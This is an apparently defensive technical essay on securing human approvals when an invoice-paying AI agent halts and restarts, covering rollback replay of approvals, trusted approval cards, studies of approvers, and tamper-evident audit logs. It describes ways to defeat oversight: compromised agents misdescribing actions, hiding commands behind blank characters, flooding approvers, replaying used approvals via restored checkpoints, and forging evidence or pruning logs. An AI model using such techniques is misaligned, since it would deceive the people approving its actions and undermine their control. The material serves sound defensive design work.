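When the invoice agent's system finds a halt marked "resuming" after a crash, it should first stop any copy of the agent that is still running. Someone can then ask the bank about payments since 10:02, and the system can include those payments in new evidence for Alice. She will have to sign again, but she needs to know about the payments anyway.

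The company can make these repeat calls rarer by having the harness write "started" to the database before it allows the agent's first action. If the entry is missing and no copy is running, the agent has done nothing, so the system can complete the restart that Alice already authorised. It should first confirm that her decision has not expired and that she is still an active principal.

### Restored snapshots

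Restoring a backup can undo the step that marks a decision as used. Suppose the company backs up the verifier's database at 10:01, Alice's "resume" takes effect at 10:02, and a disk fails at 11:00. After the company restores the backup, the halt is "waiting" again and her decision appears unused. With a four-hour limit, a copy of her record would still pass every check in the sequence.

Signatures do not help, because everything in the backup is genuine. Wu and colleagues distinguish research on whether a system can return to a consistent state from research on preventing its return to an authentic but outdated state. An ordinary backup procedure deals only with consistency. To guard against outdated states as well, the company can keep a counter on a separate system that the backup does not cover, and include its value in every evidence block. The company raises the counter each time someone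 restores the database, and the verifier rejects any decision with the old value. Alice then has to sign again for every halt that is actually open.

The same thing can happen inside the agent. Many agent frameworks let an operator rewind an agent to an earlier checkpoint, for example to retry a failed step. If the agent's state contains a single-use approval, rewinding can bring it back unused. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated approval service. When the service checked only the signature on an approval, it accepted a used one in both of two attempts. When it kept its own record of used approvals, it rejected them all. Using an approval does not change its signature, so the first result follows from the design, even though two attempts are too few to estimate a failure rate.

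Zheng and colleagues also point to a bug report about Vault, a widely used program for storing passwords and keys, in which a single-use token reappeared after someone restored a snapshot. The record that a decision has been used therefore has to be kept outside the agent, and restoring the agent must not roll back that record.

Rewinding an agent can also make it repeat payments. Zheng and colleagues restored an agent to a checkpoint from before a simulated payment, and it paid a second time in all ten trials, compared with none of ten trials without a restore. A bank can recognise a repeated payment by its reference number, but the restored model wrote a new number, so the simulated bank treated the payment as new. They propose placing a program between the agent and its tools that logs irreversible actions and, after a restore, uses another language model to judge whether a new request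 repeats a logged one. They have not yet tested it. For invoices, a simpler method is for the harness to compute the reference from the supplier's name and the invoice number, so that a repeated payment always has the same reference.

Researchers have given little attention to this side of recovery. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory over long periods, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works. It recommends treating a rollback as a change subject to the rules on authority, so that an agent cannot regain a permission by returning to an earlier state.

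### Resuming the agent that Alice reviewed

Alice's decision is about the agent as it was at 10:00. If the hosting platform restarts the agent from a 09:55 checkpoint, the agent will have no memory of the payments it made between 09:55 and 10:00. If a colleague changed its instructions or model at 10:02, the agent that resumes will differ from the one Alice reviewed.

Fernandez's evidence includes hashes of the admission baseline and the agent's history, but none of his checks compares them with the state the system is about to load. An unchanged history also does not prove that the instructions are unchanged. In the sequence above, the state hash should therefore cover the agent's memory, instructions, model version, list of tools and queued tasks. The system must start the agent from the same copy it hashed.

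The saved state may itself be the problem, for instance if a fraudulent email has left false bank details in the agent's memory. Alice may then want to resume from an earlier checkpoint, and her decision should name that checkpoint. *DART* (2026), a recovery system for agents that use tools, chooses the most recent checkpoint that its rules allow. It rejects a checkpoint if another completed step has already used the results that the rollback would undo, or if the rollback would go back past an action that its policy treats as irreversible. If no checkpoint is left, it does not roll back.

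If the invoice agent sent a payment at 09:57, these rules exclude the 09:55 checkpoint but may allow one from 09:58. If the false details were in memory by 09:58, Alice has no good checkpoint. Someone could remove the false details from the 10:00 state by hand, and the system would then have to hash the repaired state and ask Alice to approve it.

The hash cannot cover anything outside the company's systems. During a four-hour halt, a colleague may have paid an urgent invoice by hand. The harness should check that each invoice is still unpaid just before paying it.

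### A gateway that executes only what it stored

The system that Kodathala and colleagues built, called Agent Step-Up (ASU), applies the same principle to approvals given before an action. A gateway on a separate machine holds the credentials for email, payments and other services, so the agent can use them only by sending it a request. An approval takes four steps:

1. The agent requests an action. The gateway writes it in canonical form, stores it, and gives the agent only an identifier.
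2. The user sees the stored action on a phone and signs its hash with a passkey.
3. The agent returns with the identifier. In one atomic step, the gateway changes the approval's status from "approved" to "consumed".
4. The gateway carries out the action it stored.

The agent therefore cannot change the action after the approval. If it resends the details and they differ from the stored ones, the gateway reports a mismatch and does nothing else.

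In simulated attacks by Kodathala and colleagues, reusing an approval or changing the action after approval always succeeded when the approval covered only a session, and never succeeded against ASU. Speed is no reason to leave these checks out, since the gateway needed about 3.5 milliseconds to handle a request that required approval and 3.4 to verify the passkey signature, not counting network delays or the user's thinking time.

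A restart can work the same way. When the invoice agent halts, the gateway records which saved state to load, which credentials to issue and which payment limit to apply on restart. After Alice signs, the harness can request the restart but cannot supply its own version of any of these. This works only if every restart goes through the gateway.

### What the proofs cover

Kodathala and colleagues built the formal model mentioned earlier in Tamarin, which either proves a property for any number of sessions or finds an attack. The model gives the attacker full control of the agent, including every request it makes and every reply it sees. They stated 53 properties of ASU and several weaker designs, and Tamarin's results all matched their expectations, including for the properties they expected to fail.

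Single use holds without further assumptions: the gateway never carries out two actions under one approval identifier. When they removed the step that marks an approval as consumed, single use failed and the other main properties still held. The property that every action matches what the user approved depends on three assumptions:

- The user decides from the details the gateway displays, not from the agent's explanation.
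- Only the owner of the phone can register the user's first key.
- The approval page displays the same action that the phone signs.

Tamarin found an attack whenever they dropped one of the three, so the assumptions are necessary.

The proofs do not cover time. The model leaves out expiry dates and the random value in each request because the approval identifier already prevents reuse. This simplification is reasonable for proving single use, but an approval first used a month after it expired would still satisfy every proven property. The company still needs an expiry check and has to test it separately.

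The proofs also assume that the step is atomic. Each step in a Tamarin model either happens completely or not at all, so the model excludes crashes partway through a step, and it also excludes restored backups. Testing is needed to check whether the real database behaves like the model. Kodathala and colleagues, unlike Fernandez, have published their code, so a company can run such tests itself.

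### The audit of ten runtimes

Most companies will build on an existing agent runtime, the software that runs the agent and provides its pause function. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten runtimes, running test programs on nine and reading the code of the tenth. Two of the runtimes have two approval mechanisms each, so there are twelve rows of results. The table counts only results they measured by running the software.

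| Property | Rows measured | Passed | Partial | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The approval is tied to the action | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| The approval works only once | 7 | 2 | 5 | 0 |

A mechanism passed the first test if neither someone who could call its resume function nor someone with write access to its database could change the approved action. It got a partial result if it withstood only the person who could call the resume function. In the four failures, someone who could resume the run, later code in the same run, or an altered message history could change what the agent did after the approval. The researchers rated one of these failures low in severity.

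The five partial results for single use have the same cause. The runtime records that it has used an approval, but it keeps that record in the run's own saved state. If someone restores an earlier state, the record is lost and the approval works again. The two mechanisms that passed avoid this problem by requesting approval again for every action.

These results describe what a developer gets by default. Kodathala and colleagues note that a careful team can close several of the gaps, for example by storing each approval with its own random value and letting only a trusted service resume a run. A company with halted agents should do both, and keep its list of open halts outside the runtime. It should also repeat its tests after every update. The researchers ran the same test on three releases of one framework. The newest no longer carried out an action twice when someone resubmitted a used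 approval, but it still did so after a rollback. In all three releases, someone who could resume a run could also change the approved action.

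## What the person sees before signing

The verifier can establish that Alice signed a record, but not that she understood it. If her phone displays the exact line it is about to sign, she can read the drift score and the time of the halt, but the agent's baseline and history appear only as hashes. Nobody can tell from `e07a` which suppliers the agent has paid. She needs other software to show her the history in readable form, so her decision depends on what that software shows her.

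### Valid signatures on false evidence

The software that shows Alice what she is signing may have a fault, or an attacker may control it. An attacker who cannot forge Alice's signature may still persuade her to sign false evidence.

Suppose an attacker has taken over the harness and sent €40,000 to their own account. They record the cause of the halt as a brief outage, set the drift to 0.21, and remove the payment from the history before hashing it. Alice sees a minor fault and signs "resume". All five of the verifier's checks pass, because nobody altered the evidence after she signed it.

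Fernandez points out that only the system can correctly produce the evidence, since it alone holds the baseline, the drift score and the history. Nothing else in his design can therefore contradict that evidence, so the company should give Alice at least one source that the harness cannot write to, such as the bank's own list of payments. If the bank lists a payment that is missing from the history, the evidence is wrong even if its hash is valid.

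The program that draws Alice's screen can also hash the history it displays and compare the result with the hash in the evidence. A match shows that she is reading the history her signature will cover, but it doesn't show that the history is true.

### Showing what the signature covers

Security engineers call this principle "what you see is what you sign". Kodathala and colleagues explain that it fails whenever the display belongs to someone who gains from a mismatch between what is shown and what is signed. An agent usually controls the chat window or terminal where it asks for approval. The request therefore needs a trusted path, in which trusted code displays the request and nothing else can change it before the person sees it.

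Europe's dynamic linking rule for payments applies the same principle. It ties a payment code to one amount and one payee, and the payer must see both while authenticating. Cryptography secures the link, but only the design of the screen can ensure that the payer sees the right amount and payee.

The payee and amount are enough for approving a bank transfer, but most agent actions require more detail. Kodathala and colleagues compared a screen that showed only the payee and amount with a card that showed every detail, using a simulated approver that sometimes overlooked differences and an agent that described its actions truthfully. Attacks succeeded 20% of the time with the screen and 6% with the card, because the screen left out details such as an email's subject, its text and any extra recipients.

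In this system, the gateway generates the card the person sees from the action it has stored. The agent's own explanation appears in a collapsed box marked as untrusted. In one example, a user asks an agent to email a report to the user's boss, and the compromised agent adds a blind copy to an outside address. The agent's description mentions only the boss, so someone who read only that would see nothing suspicious, but the card's title lists both addresses.

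Trusted code must also guard against misleading text inside the action. In one attack, the agent put 3,000 blank characters in front of a harmful command to push it off the screen. The card replaces the blank characters with a count and flags the command. It also shows names chosen by the agent separately from its own labels, so the agent cannot add a field called "Verified". The invoice agent's card needs the same protection against suppliers, who choose the names on their invoices.

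Different actions must also produce different cards. Kodathala and colleagues tested a form prompt in the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Payments of 10 to one account and 10,000 to another produced identical requests, and both went through after the user accepted. However, the standard directs sensitive requests to a different mode.

### A card for the invoice agent

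*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files, traces 31 of them partly to approval prompts that did not inform the user. A prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, for example, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains. "Resume" is just as opaque, because it authorises whatever the agent does next. Alice's card should spell that out:

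```
INVOICE AGENT, LIVE SYSTEM      Halted 6 Oct 2026, 10:00 UTC

Why it halted   Drift 0.31, threshold 0.20
                3 payments matched no purchase order

Instruction     "Pay invoices that match a purchase order."

Last hour       42 payments, 11,930 euros             [bank]
                "Norvik Supplies"  480 euros  new supplier
                "Norvik Supplies"  495 euros  new supplier
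                "Hallam Print"     310 euros

Pending         "Norvik Supplies"  490 euros, blocked
                30 payments set for midnight, 9,640 euros,
                on hold                      [payment queue]

Not known       Whether someone filed the orders late

RESUME          Agent pays invoices under 500 euros
                until 18:00 today or its next halt
                No limit on the total
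                The blocked 490 euros go to Norvik Supplies
                The 30 held payments stay on hold

DENY            The agent may never make the blocked payment
                The agent stays stopped
                Payments already made are not reversed

Decide by 14:00 UTC. Without an answer, the agent stays stopped.

Agent's explanation (unverified)                      [open]
```

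All the payments to Norvik Supplies are below 500 euros, so the limit Alice had in mind would not have stopped any of them. She might not have noticed this on a screen that showed only the limit. She can now ask whether Norvik is a real supplier, and add a limit on the day's total before she signs.

The person sees the system's reason for the halt before anything the agent has written. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends this order because a model can attach a calm description to a dangerous command. It also recommends that approving a flagged request take more than a single tap, and that a person be able only to refuse requests from a locked phone. These rules should apply to every persistent halt. Alice should be able to use her lock screen to keep the agent stopped, but not to restart it.

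Several other lines follow the design principles for approval requests proposed in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026). A request should quote the user's original instruction, show the exact action, state its combined effect with earlier steps, and link each claim to evidence, with any gaps visible. In the paper's example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into `report.csv` and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so the reviewer can recognise the violation only by knowing how the agent made the file.

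The "deny" section has to spell out what happens to the agent's other work, because Fernandez's definition bars one action and leaves the rest unsettled. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of another 115 about permission requests. It recommends that tools distinguish refusing a single action from rejecting a whole approach, and make clear which actions the user can reverse. "Recalibrate" needs its own screen, with the old and new baselines side by side in figures Alice can read.

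The ten signed fields contain little of what this card shows. For the signature to cover what Alice reads, the company has to put the card's data, or a hash of it, into the evidence block. If the facts change while the card is open, for example because a clerk reports another strange payment, the system should withdraw the card and prepare a new one.

### Experiments with simulated approvers

Kodathala and colleagues measured what a trusted card contributes by replaying 609 pairs of tasks and attacks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in material that an agent reads. The agent requested the attacker's action but described it as what the user had asked for. When the approver saw only this description, 54% of the attacks succeeded. With the trusted card, 3% did, all through actions that the policy allowed without approval.

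The approver here was a program that compared the whole card with what the task required. The researchers call it an upper bound because no person reads that carefully. They also tried a program that accepted the agent's explanation whenever it was shown. For this approver the card made no difference, and 54% of the attacks still succeeded. Removing the explanation cut that to 5%. The agent's explanation may be useful to Alice, but she should form a view of the case before opening the explanation.

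In another experiment, 15 language models acted as approvers and judged 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests that resembled attacks. They caught 30% of the attacks when they saw the agent's descriptions and 98% when they saw the cards. They refused none of the harmless requests with the descriptions and 16% with the cards. Of those 103 refusals, 88 cited a placeholder that the test material had where the text of a message should have been. Without those 88, the refusal rate would have been about 2%.

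Showing the trusted card on a separate phone had no measurable benefit over showing it on the agent's own machine. The results were the same in every AgentDojo test and in 137 of 140 combinations of scripted attack and approver. The other three differed because only the phone version offered an "allow similar" option. But none of the attacks interfered with the machine's display, so the tests could not show whether a phone would help against one that did. The reasons for using a separate device are still that the agent might control its own machine and that outsiders need a signature they can check.

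The experiments show that the card contains the information an approver needs to catch these attacks, and that language models use it. They included no people, so they don't show whether Alice would use it.

### How people respond to approval requests

Hossain and colleagues tested their design on 80 volunteers. Each volunteer used one of four screens to judge 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

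| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Exact action, original instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts, and the benefit of arranging them is less certain. After adjustment, the last two screens differed by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse with the facts arranged. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen. Alice's card may therefore need to show such a chain step by step.

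Even with the best screen, which showed correct information, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. But in a separate test, the software that produces these summaries detected only 107 of 120 violations, missing seven and reporting six as unknown. Nobody has yet tested whether reviewers notice a wrong summary, which Alice would face if an attacker controlled the evidence.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without software backgrounds as they supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. People who had to decide on every action spent about eight seconds on each decision and approved these seven 40% of the time. Not every approval was necessarily a mistake, since some people may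 have welcomed the extra help.

Approvers may also become less careful with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 repeat reviewers through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. Their approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while comments per review fell by 22%. In the same projects, approval of code written by humans fell over the period.

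The agents' code may have improved, and Yu and colleagues did not measure its quality directly. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), another study of code review, also found a change in reviewers' behaviour, but not the expected decline in the language of their reviews. There is good evidence that experienced reviewers approve more, but weaker evidence that they do so out of carelessness.

### Too many requests

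People took 33 seconds per card with Hossain and colleagues' best screen. At that pace, Alice would need 16.5 hours to read the cards for the 1,800 signed decisions in Fernandez's simulation, not counting checks such as calling the bank. The simulation deliberately made the agent drift, so a real agent should halt far less often. A company that sees a halt rate anywhere near the simulation's should fix the agent or its threshold before looking for faster approvers.

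An attacker can also create requests in the hope that Alice will eventually approve one. Kodathala and colleagues simulated up to 30 such requests in a session. Without limits, the attack always succeeded against an approver that sometimes overlooked differences. Their gateway allows one open request per session and three per user, merges identical requests, and locks out an agent after three refusals. With these limits, the attack still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time. This is roughly the expected rate, since an approver who misses one harmful request in five has a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of missing at least one of three.

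The company should limit restarts rather than halts. For example, after the third halt in a day, the invoice agent could stay stopped until two principals have investigated together. An attacker then gets fewer chances, and the agent can still halt as often as necessary.

Grouping also reduces the number of cards. If the bank's risk service fails and twelve agents halt, Alice can read one card about the outage with a line for each agent. Any agent with another fault or a different pending action should appear on a separate card, because otherwise she could approve a harmful restart among eleven harmless ones without noticing it. The verifier still needs a decision tied to each halt, so her phone can sign twelve times after she confirms once.

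It is hard to sort halts into routine and serious ones. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers rated the risk of 125 agent actions and agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.52 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A program that decides which halts get a full card will therefore make choices that some principals would dispute.

Asking people less often does not guarantee better decisions either. Some of Yan's participants set rules in advance for categories such as spending money or deleting things. This cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but the group blocked about 20 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than those asked every time. They had chosen "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. The groups were not fully randomised, because Yan later recruited extra people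 only for the group that set rules. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a settled preference, so ten "resume" decisions from Alice do not justify a rule that restarts the agent automatically.

Fernandez's record already has a field for her reason, but none of these studies tested whether filling in such a field makes the signer think. If the field accepts "ok", many signers will probably type just that. It would be better to ask for something Fernandez can answer only after checking, such as the number of the late purchase order, which the system can then look up.

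The company should ask Alice for a written paragraph only when she restarts the agent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions and were less likely to correct its errors when doing so took extra effort. If Alice had to write a paragraph to refuse but could resume with a tap, she would be more likely to resume. The form should make it easier to keep the agent stopped than to restart it.

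Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having someone examine long runs of approvals. Alice, Bob and Carol could take weekly turns, and Bob could reread a few of Alice's cards whenever she approves twenty restarts in a row. If he would have refused some of those restarts, the company has found the problem before an auditor does.

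## What the evidence record should contain

Bob can reread Alice's cards only if the company has kept them and the facts they showed. An auditor or a court will need more than Bob does, because they were not there and have no reason to trust the company's account. They can answer only some of their questions from the ten fields that Fernandez defines.

### An investigator's questions

Suppose a supplier complains in March 2027 that the invoice agent paid a fraudster in October 2026, and an investigator wants to know why the agent was running. The table groups the useful fields by the questions she is likely to ask. EP is the EMILIA Protocol, the format in Schrock's receipt draft. A dash means a design's documents do not list the field, and a dagger (†) marks a proposed field that none of the three designs includes.

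| Question | Field | What it helps to prove | APB | HARP | EP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which agent halted? | Agent's identity | Whether it was the live agent or a test copy | – | – | Yes |
| | Halt number † | Which requests and decisions concern the same halt | – | – | – |
| Why did it halt? | Cause | The system's explanation | Yes | – | Agent's own reason, optional |
| | Drift score | How far behaviour had moved | Yes | – | – |
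| | Threshold † | Whether that score was high | – | – | – |
| What did the company know? | Hashes of history and baseline | That files produced later are the original ones | Yes | – | – |
| | Model, instructions and tools † | Which software was running | – | – | – |
| | Policy version | Which rules applied | – | – | Yes |
| Whom did it ask? | Approvers and number required | Who could have answered | – | – | Yes |
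| | Times of notices † | How long each person had | – | – | – |
| What did they see? | Digest of the display | What the software was supposed to show | – | – | Optional |
| What did they decide? | Decision and signature | Which key approved or refused | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| | Reason | What the signer claimed to rely on | Yes | – | – |
| | Scope | What the decision permitted | Free text | Three fixed options | One exact action |
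| Did they have authority then? | Registry version | Whether the registry listed the key as active | – | – | Proof of the key's entry |
| | Signing time | When the signer claims to have signed | – | – | Yes, outside the signature |
| | Independent timestamp † | That the signature already existed | – | – | – |
| Did the system use the decision? | Record of use | That the decision took effect | Log entry | Status only | Yes |
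| What followed? | State loaded and outcome † | What restarted, and what it did | – | – | – |

The HARP column draws on the core specification and the field list in HARP's *Protocol Overview*. HARP Protocol also allows optional metadata and extension fields, which the hash covers, so a company could add most of the missing items. But it should not assume that a compliant product keeps them, because HARP Protocol lists audit logging as a requirement only for the highest of its three compliance levels.

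EP records the policy version as a hash of the exact rules in force. A signature given under one version does not satisfy a requirement under another, even if both have the same name. The invoice agent's record needs such a hash too, because a threshold may change from 0.20 in October to 0.35 by March.

EP has an optional procedure for the display. Software turns the action into text by fixed rules and hashes the text, and the approver signs that hash with everything else. An auditor can later repeat the process and compare the hashes. A match shows that the text belonged to the action, but Schrock notes that it does not show that the text reached the screen or that anyone understood it. To repeat the process for Alice's card, the auditor needs the card's data and the version of the program that drew it.

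### Keeping what the hashes refer to

A hash can't be checked without the data it was computed from, so the company has to keep the agent's history, the baseline, the instructions, the card's data, the policies and the old versions of the registry. It must keep the exact bytes that the system hashed. If an export program rewrites the dates in another format, the hash will no longer match even though the facts are the same, and the investigator will reasonably wonder what else changed.

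A company that rents its model can record the provider's exact version name and the sampling settings, but the provider may later withdraw that version. Even an identical model may give a different answer on a second run. The record should therefore contain what the model produced and what each tool returned, so that nobody has to rerun the agent to find out.

A hash also fails to hide a value that has few possibilities. A payment between 0.01 and 500.00 euros has only 50,000 possible amounts, and a laptop can hash them all in about a second to find the one that matches the record. Schrock's draft lets a company replace sensitive values with salted hashes, where the software adds a random value before hashing. Nobody can then check a guess without the random value, so the company should store that value with the private data and not in the record.

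### Refusals and requests that nobody answered

Alice's "deny" leaves the same kind of signed record as her "resume". If she never answers, Fernandez's log has no entry for the request, because it stores only signed decisions. HARP Protocol marks an unanswered request "expired", and uses the same status when an approval runs out before the software has acted on it. Schrock treats committed, denied and expired requests as final, so nobody can turn an old refusal into an approval. His draft also has the approver sign a refusal, but the system assembles a full receipt only for a committed decision. A company using EP therefore needs its own way to file denied and expired requests.

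The record should include refusals as well as approvals. Otherwise, an administrator could ask Alice, delete her "deny" and ask Bob. If both decisions are recorded, an investigator can see that Alice refused at 10:20 and Bob agreed at 10:45, and can ask what changed in between.

Refusals also help the company judge its procedure. Schrock recommends tracking how often approvers refuse and how quickly they sign, since a signature a few seconds after opening the card suggests that nobody read the card. To measure signing speed, the approval service has to record when it delivered the card and when Alice opened it.

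The record should also include failed authorisation attempts. Fernandez's verifier returns different errors for an invalid signature and for too few signatures, so the company can distinguish an attack from a colleague who hasn't signed yet. Thirty invalid signatures in Alice's name in one night deserve attention even if none restarted the agent. The company should keep failed attempts in a separate file with a size limit, because an attacker can make any number of them.

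### Fernandez's chained log

Fernandez stores signed records in a log that links each entry to the one before it. The link is an HMAC, the shared-secret code described earlier. For entry *i*, the program computes

cᵢ = HMAC(K, *i* ‖ APBᵢ ‖ cᵢ₋₁)

where K is the secret key, APBᵢ is the record and cᵢ₋₁ is the code of the previous entry. If someone changes entry 5 without knowing K, its code no longer matches. Removing entry 5 doesn't work either, because entry 6 contains a code that the check can no longer find.

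He tested five ways to tamper with a log of ten entries, 100 times each:

- changing the drift score in a middle entry
- removing the middle entry
- swapping the first two entries
- replacing an entry's code with random characters
- forging the first entry's code and copying it into the second entry, so that the two still seemed to connect

The check detected all 500 attempts. As with the tampered signatures, the repetitions add little.

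In all five tests the attacker lacked K. But the program that writes the log has to use K, so an administrator or a compromised process with access to that program can use it too. Either could delete a middle entry, renumber the later ones and recompute their codes, and the altered log would pass the check. This would take a fraction of a second even for the 1,800 records in Fernandez's simulation.

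None of the tests removed the newest entries. If someone deletes entries 9 and 10 from the ten-entry log, the remaining eight are exactly what the log contained before the program wrote entry 9, and all their codes match. Fernandez's statement that any deletion breaks the chain is therefore true only if a later entry remains. An administrator doesn't need K to hide this morning's decision unless the company has stored the log's length elsewhere.

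An outsider cannot check these codes without K, and anyone who has K can also forge them. Schrock therefore bars shared-secret codes from offline verification, and gives an HMAC-chained audit log as his example of what outsiders cannot verify.

Every decision also contains its principal's signature, which limits the damage. Someone with K can remove Alice's "deny" but cannot turn it into a "resume". Expired requests, notices and outcomes have no principal's signature and depend entirely on the chain, so whoever holds K can rewrite them freely.

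### Signed checkpoints, Merkle trees and outside logs

To stop the company from rewriting its own log, someone else has to keep a record of what the log contained. The simplest such record is a signed checkpoint. Every evening the log program signs the number of entries and the code of the last entry, and sends both to the company's accountant. If the checkpoint of 6 October gives 417 entries and the December copy of the log has only 416 up to that date, an entry is missing. The chain should use an ordinary hash instead of an HMAC, so that the accountant can recompute it.

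Entries written since the last checkpoint are unprotected. If an agent halts only a few times a week, a checkpoint after every decision is practical.

The accountant needs the whole log to check a chain. A Merkle tree removes this requirement. The program hashes every entry, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single root hash remains. For four entries with hashes *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*:

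root = H( H(*a* ‖ *b*) ‖ H(*c* ‖ *d*) )

To prove that the third entry is in the log, the company supplies the entry along with *d* and H(*a* ‖ *b*). The investigator computes *c* from the entry, uses the two supplied hashes to compute the root, and compares the result with the root in a signed checkpoint. She doesn't see the other three entries. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. The example receipt in Schrock's draft comes from a log of 90,210 entries, where a proof needs at most 17 hashes, or 544 bytes. A similar proof can show that today's tree still contains everything in yesterday's.

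If the code that checks these proofs accepts an empty proof (one with no hashes), it treats an entry's own hash as the root, so someone could present a single forged entry as part of a log of any size. Schrock allows an empty proof only for a log with exactly one entry.

A Merkle tree doesn't prevent the operator from keeping two logs and showing one to the accountant and the other to the bank, who will notice only if they compare checkpoints. Schrock recommends that independent witnesses countersign each checkpoint after verifying the log's signature and, where required, the checkpoint's consistency with the last one they accepted. Several programs run by one operator do not count as independent witnesses.

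The company can also submit a hash of each entry to a transparency log run by someone else. Certificate Transparency, a 2013 standard for public logs of website certificates, made this approach familiar. SCITT, an architecture for similar logs of signed statements, became an Internet standards document in June 2026. SCITT deliberately doesn't define what entries mean, so an entry recording Alice's decision shows that somebody submitted it, but her authority has to be checked separately.

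| Method | Who can check it | Deleting the newest entries | Showing people different logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMAC chain | Anyone with the secret key | Goes unnoticed | Goes unnoticed |
| Hash chain with signed checkpoints | An outsider with the whole log | Visible back to the last checkpoint | Visible if recipients compare checkpoints |
| Merkle tree with signed checkpoints | An outsider with one entry and its proof | As above | As above |
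| Outside log with witnesses | As above | Visible for entries already submitted | Visible unless the witnesses fail or collude |

Fernandez left out a Merkle tree because he considers it a tool for distributed logs, and he suggests adding one, anchored in a public log, when several organisations are involved. But a company with a single server may also need one if outsiders don't trust it. For the invoice agent, I would start by sending checkpoints to the accountant, and add a tree if suppliers or insurers begin asking to see individual decisions.

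These methods protect only what the system has logged. If someone restarts the agent by a route that bypasses the log, the log will look complete and consistent but omit the restart. The company should therefore regularly compare the log with the hosting platform's list of starts and the bank's list of payments. A payment at 03:00 from an agent that the log shows as halted means the halt failed.

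### EMILIA Protocol receipts

Kodathala and colleagues audited runtimes and found none that produces a record a third party can verify. Schrock's receipt is a detailed attempt to define such a record. It covers approval before an action, and restarting an agent is an action, so the format could hold Alice's decision to restart one.

The system first describes the action in canonical JSON and hashes it. For each approver, it prepares a context containing this hash, the policy version, the names of the agent and the approver, the system that may accept the approval, a random value, and a deadline. The approver signs the context's hash, preferably with a passkey. When the decision takes effect, the system marks it as used and assembles the receipt from the action, the contexts, the signatures, the record of use, proof of each approver's entry in the directory, and a Merkle proof with its checkpoint.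 A verifier that already trusts the log's and the directory's keys can check all of this offline.

An investigator should check the key class first. In classes A and B, the approver holds the key. In class C, the company running the approval service signs on the approver's behalf, so the signature is only that company's assertion that someone approved. The draft keeps class C for existing systems and requires their receipts to carry the class C label.

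The format is set out in an individual Internet-Draft, a kind of document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). Schrock posted the latest revision, 12, on 16 August 2026, and it expires on 17 February 2027 unless he replaces it. The IETF's entry for the previous revision lists no working stream and no formal standing. Schrock has marked the draft for the standards track, but that is his own intention and not the IETF's.

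Schrock is unusually frank about what a valid receipt leaves open. It does not establish:

- that the approver's identifier belongs to a particular person, which depends on the directory
- that the approver saw a faithful display, understood it or acted freely
- that the key or the approval is still valid today
- that no separate system has used the same approval
- that the action was lawful or safe
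- that the action took place
- that the log's operator showed everyone the same log

The software also lags behind the specification. Schrock's team has verifiers in three programming languages, but all three are in one repository, so their agreement is weak evidence that the specification is clear. In July 2026, a separately written verifier passed 164 test cases from an older and smaller set than the current one. The reference software still lacks three required features, including the label that shows whether the system carrying out the action enforces the receipt or only files it. A company can use the format's ideas now, but it would be early to depend on the format itself.

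### When no authorisation is on file

Many formats for recording agents' actions include a field for human approval but don't define what belongs in it. Schrock (2026), in *Binding Named-Human Authorization Evidence into Agent-Action Records*, counts eleven such formats and proposes common rules. Under these rules, an entry like `approved: true` does not count as evidence unless it comes with a signed approval or a hash of one. The approval must cover the same action as the record. Software must also report separately whether the signature is mathematically valid and whether the reader trusts the key behind it.

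The rules on missing approvals are the most useful part. Suppose the investigator finds that the invoice agent restarted on 12 October but finds no decision for that restart. According to Schrock, the missing decision proves nothing by itself, since the company may have lost the file. It becomes evidence only when somebody signs a statement of which sources they searched, when, and what they were looking for. Even then, the statement proves only that the search found no approval, and one may still have existed.

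His receipt draft makes a stronger claim, that if policy requires a signed approval for an action, the lack of a valid receipt remains evidence that someone bypassed the control. The two positions are compatible if the strength of the evidence depends on the log. If every restart has to pass the verifier and the accountant holds a checkpoint from after 12 October, a missing entry is strong evidence of a bypass. If the log is an HMAC chain whose last entries anyone could have deleted, the entry may be missing only because a file was lost. The company has to treat the restart as unauthorised in either case, because the rule requires approval and there is no record of it.

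The evidence record should not copy the binding draft's definition of "denial", which covers a refusal, a revoked approval and a recorded expiry. All three keep the agent stopped, but the investigator will want to know whether Alice judged the agent dangerous or did not respond in time.

### Privacy, retention and access

The history that makes the record useful also contains suppliers' bank details, employees' emails and whatever else the agent has read. HARP advises against keeping full prompts in audit logs unless someone has deliberately chosen to, and warns that saved session states may contain sensitive data. Discarding this material would leave the investigator with hashes but not the data they were computed from. It is better to keep signatures, hashes and short fields in the log, and the history in a restricted archive.

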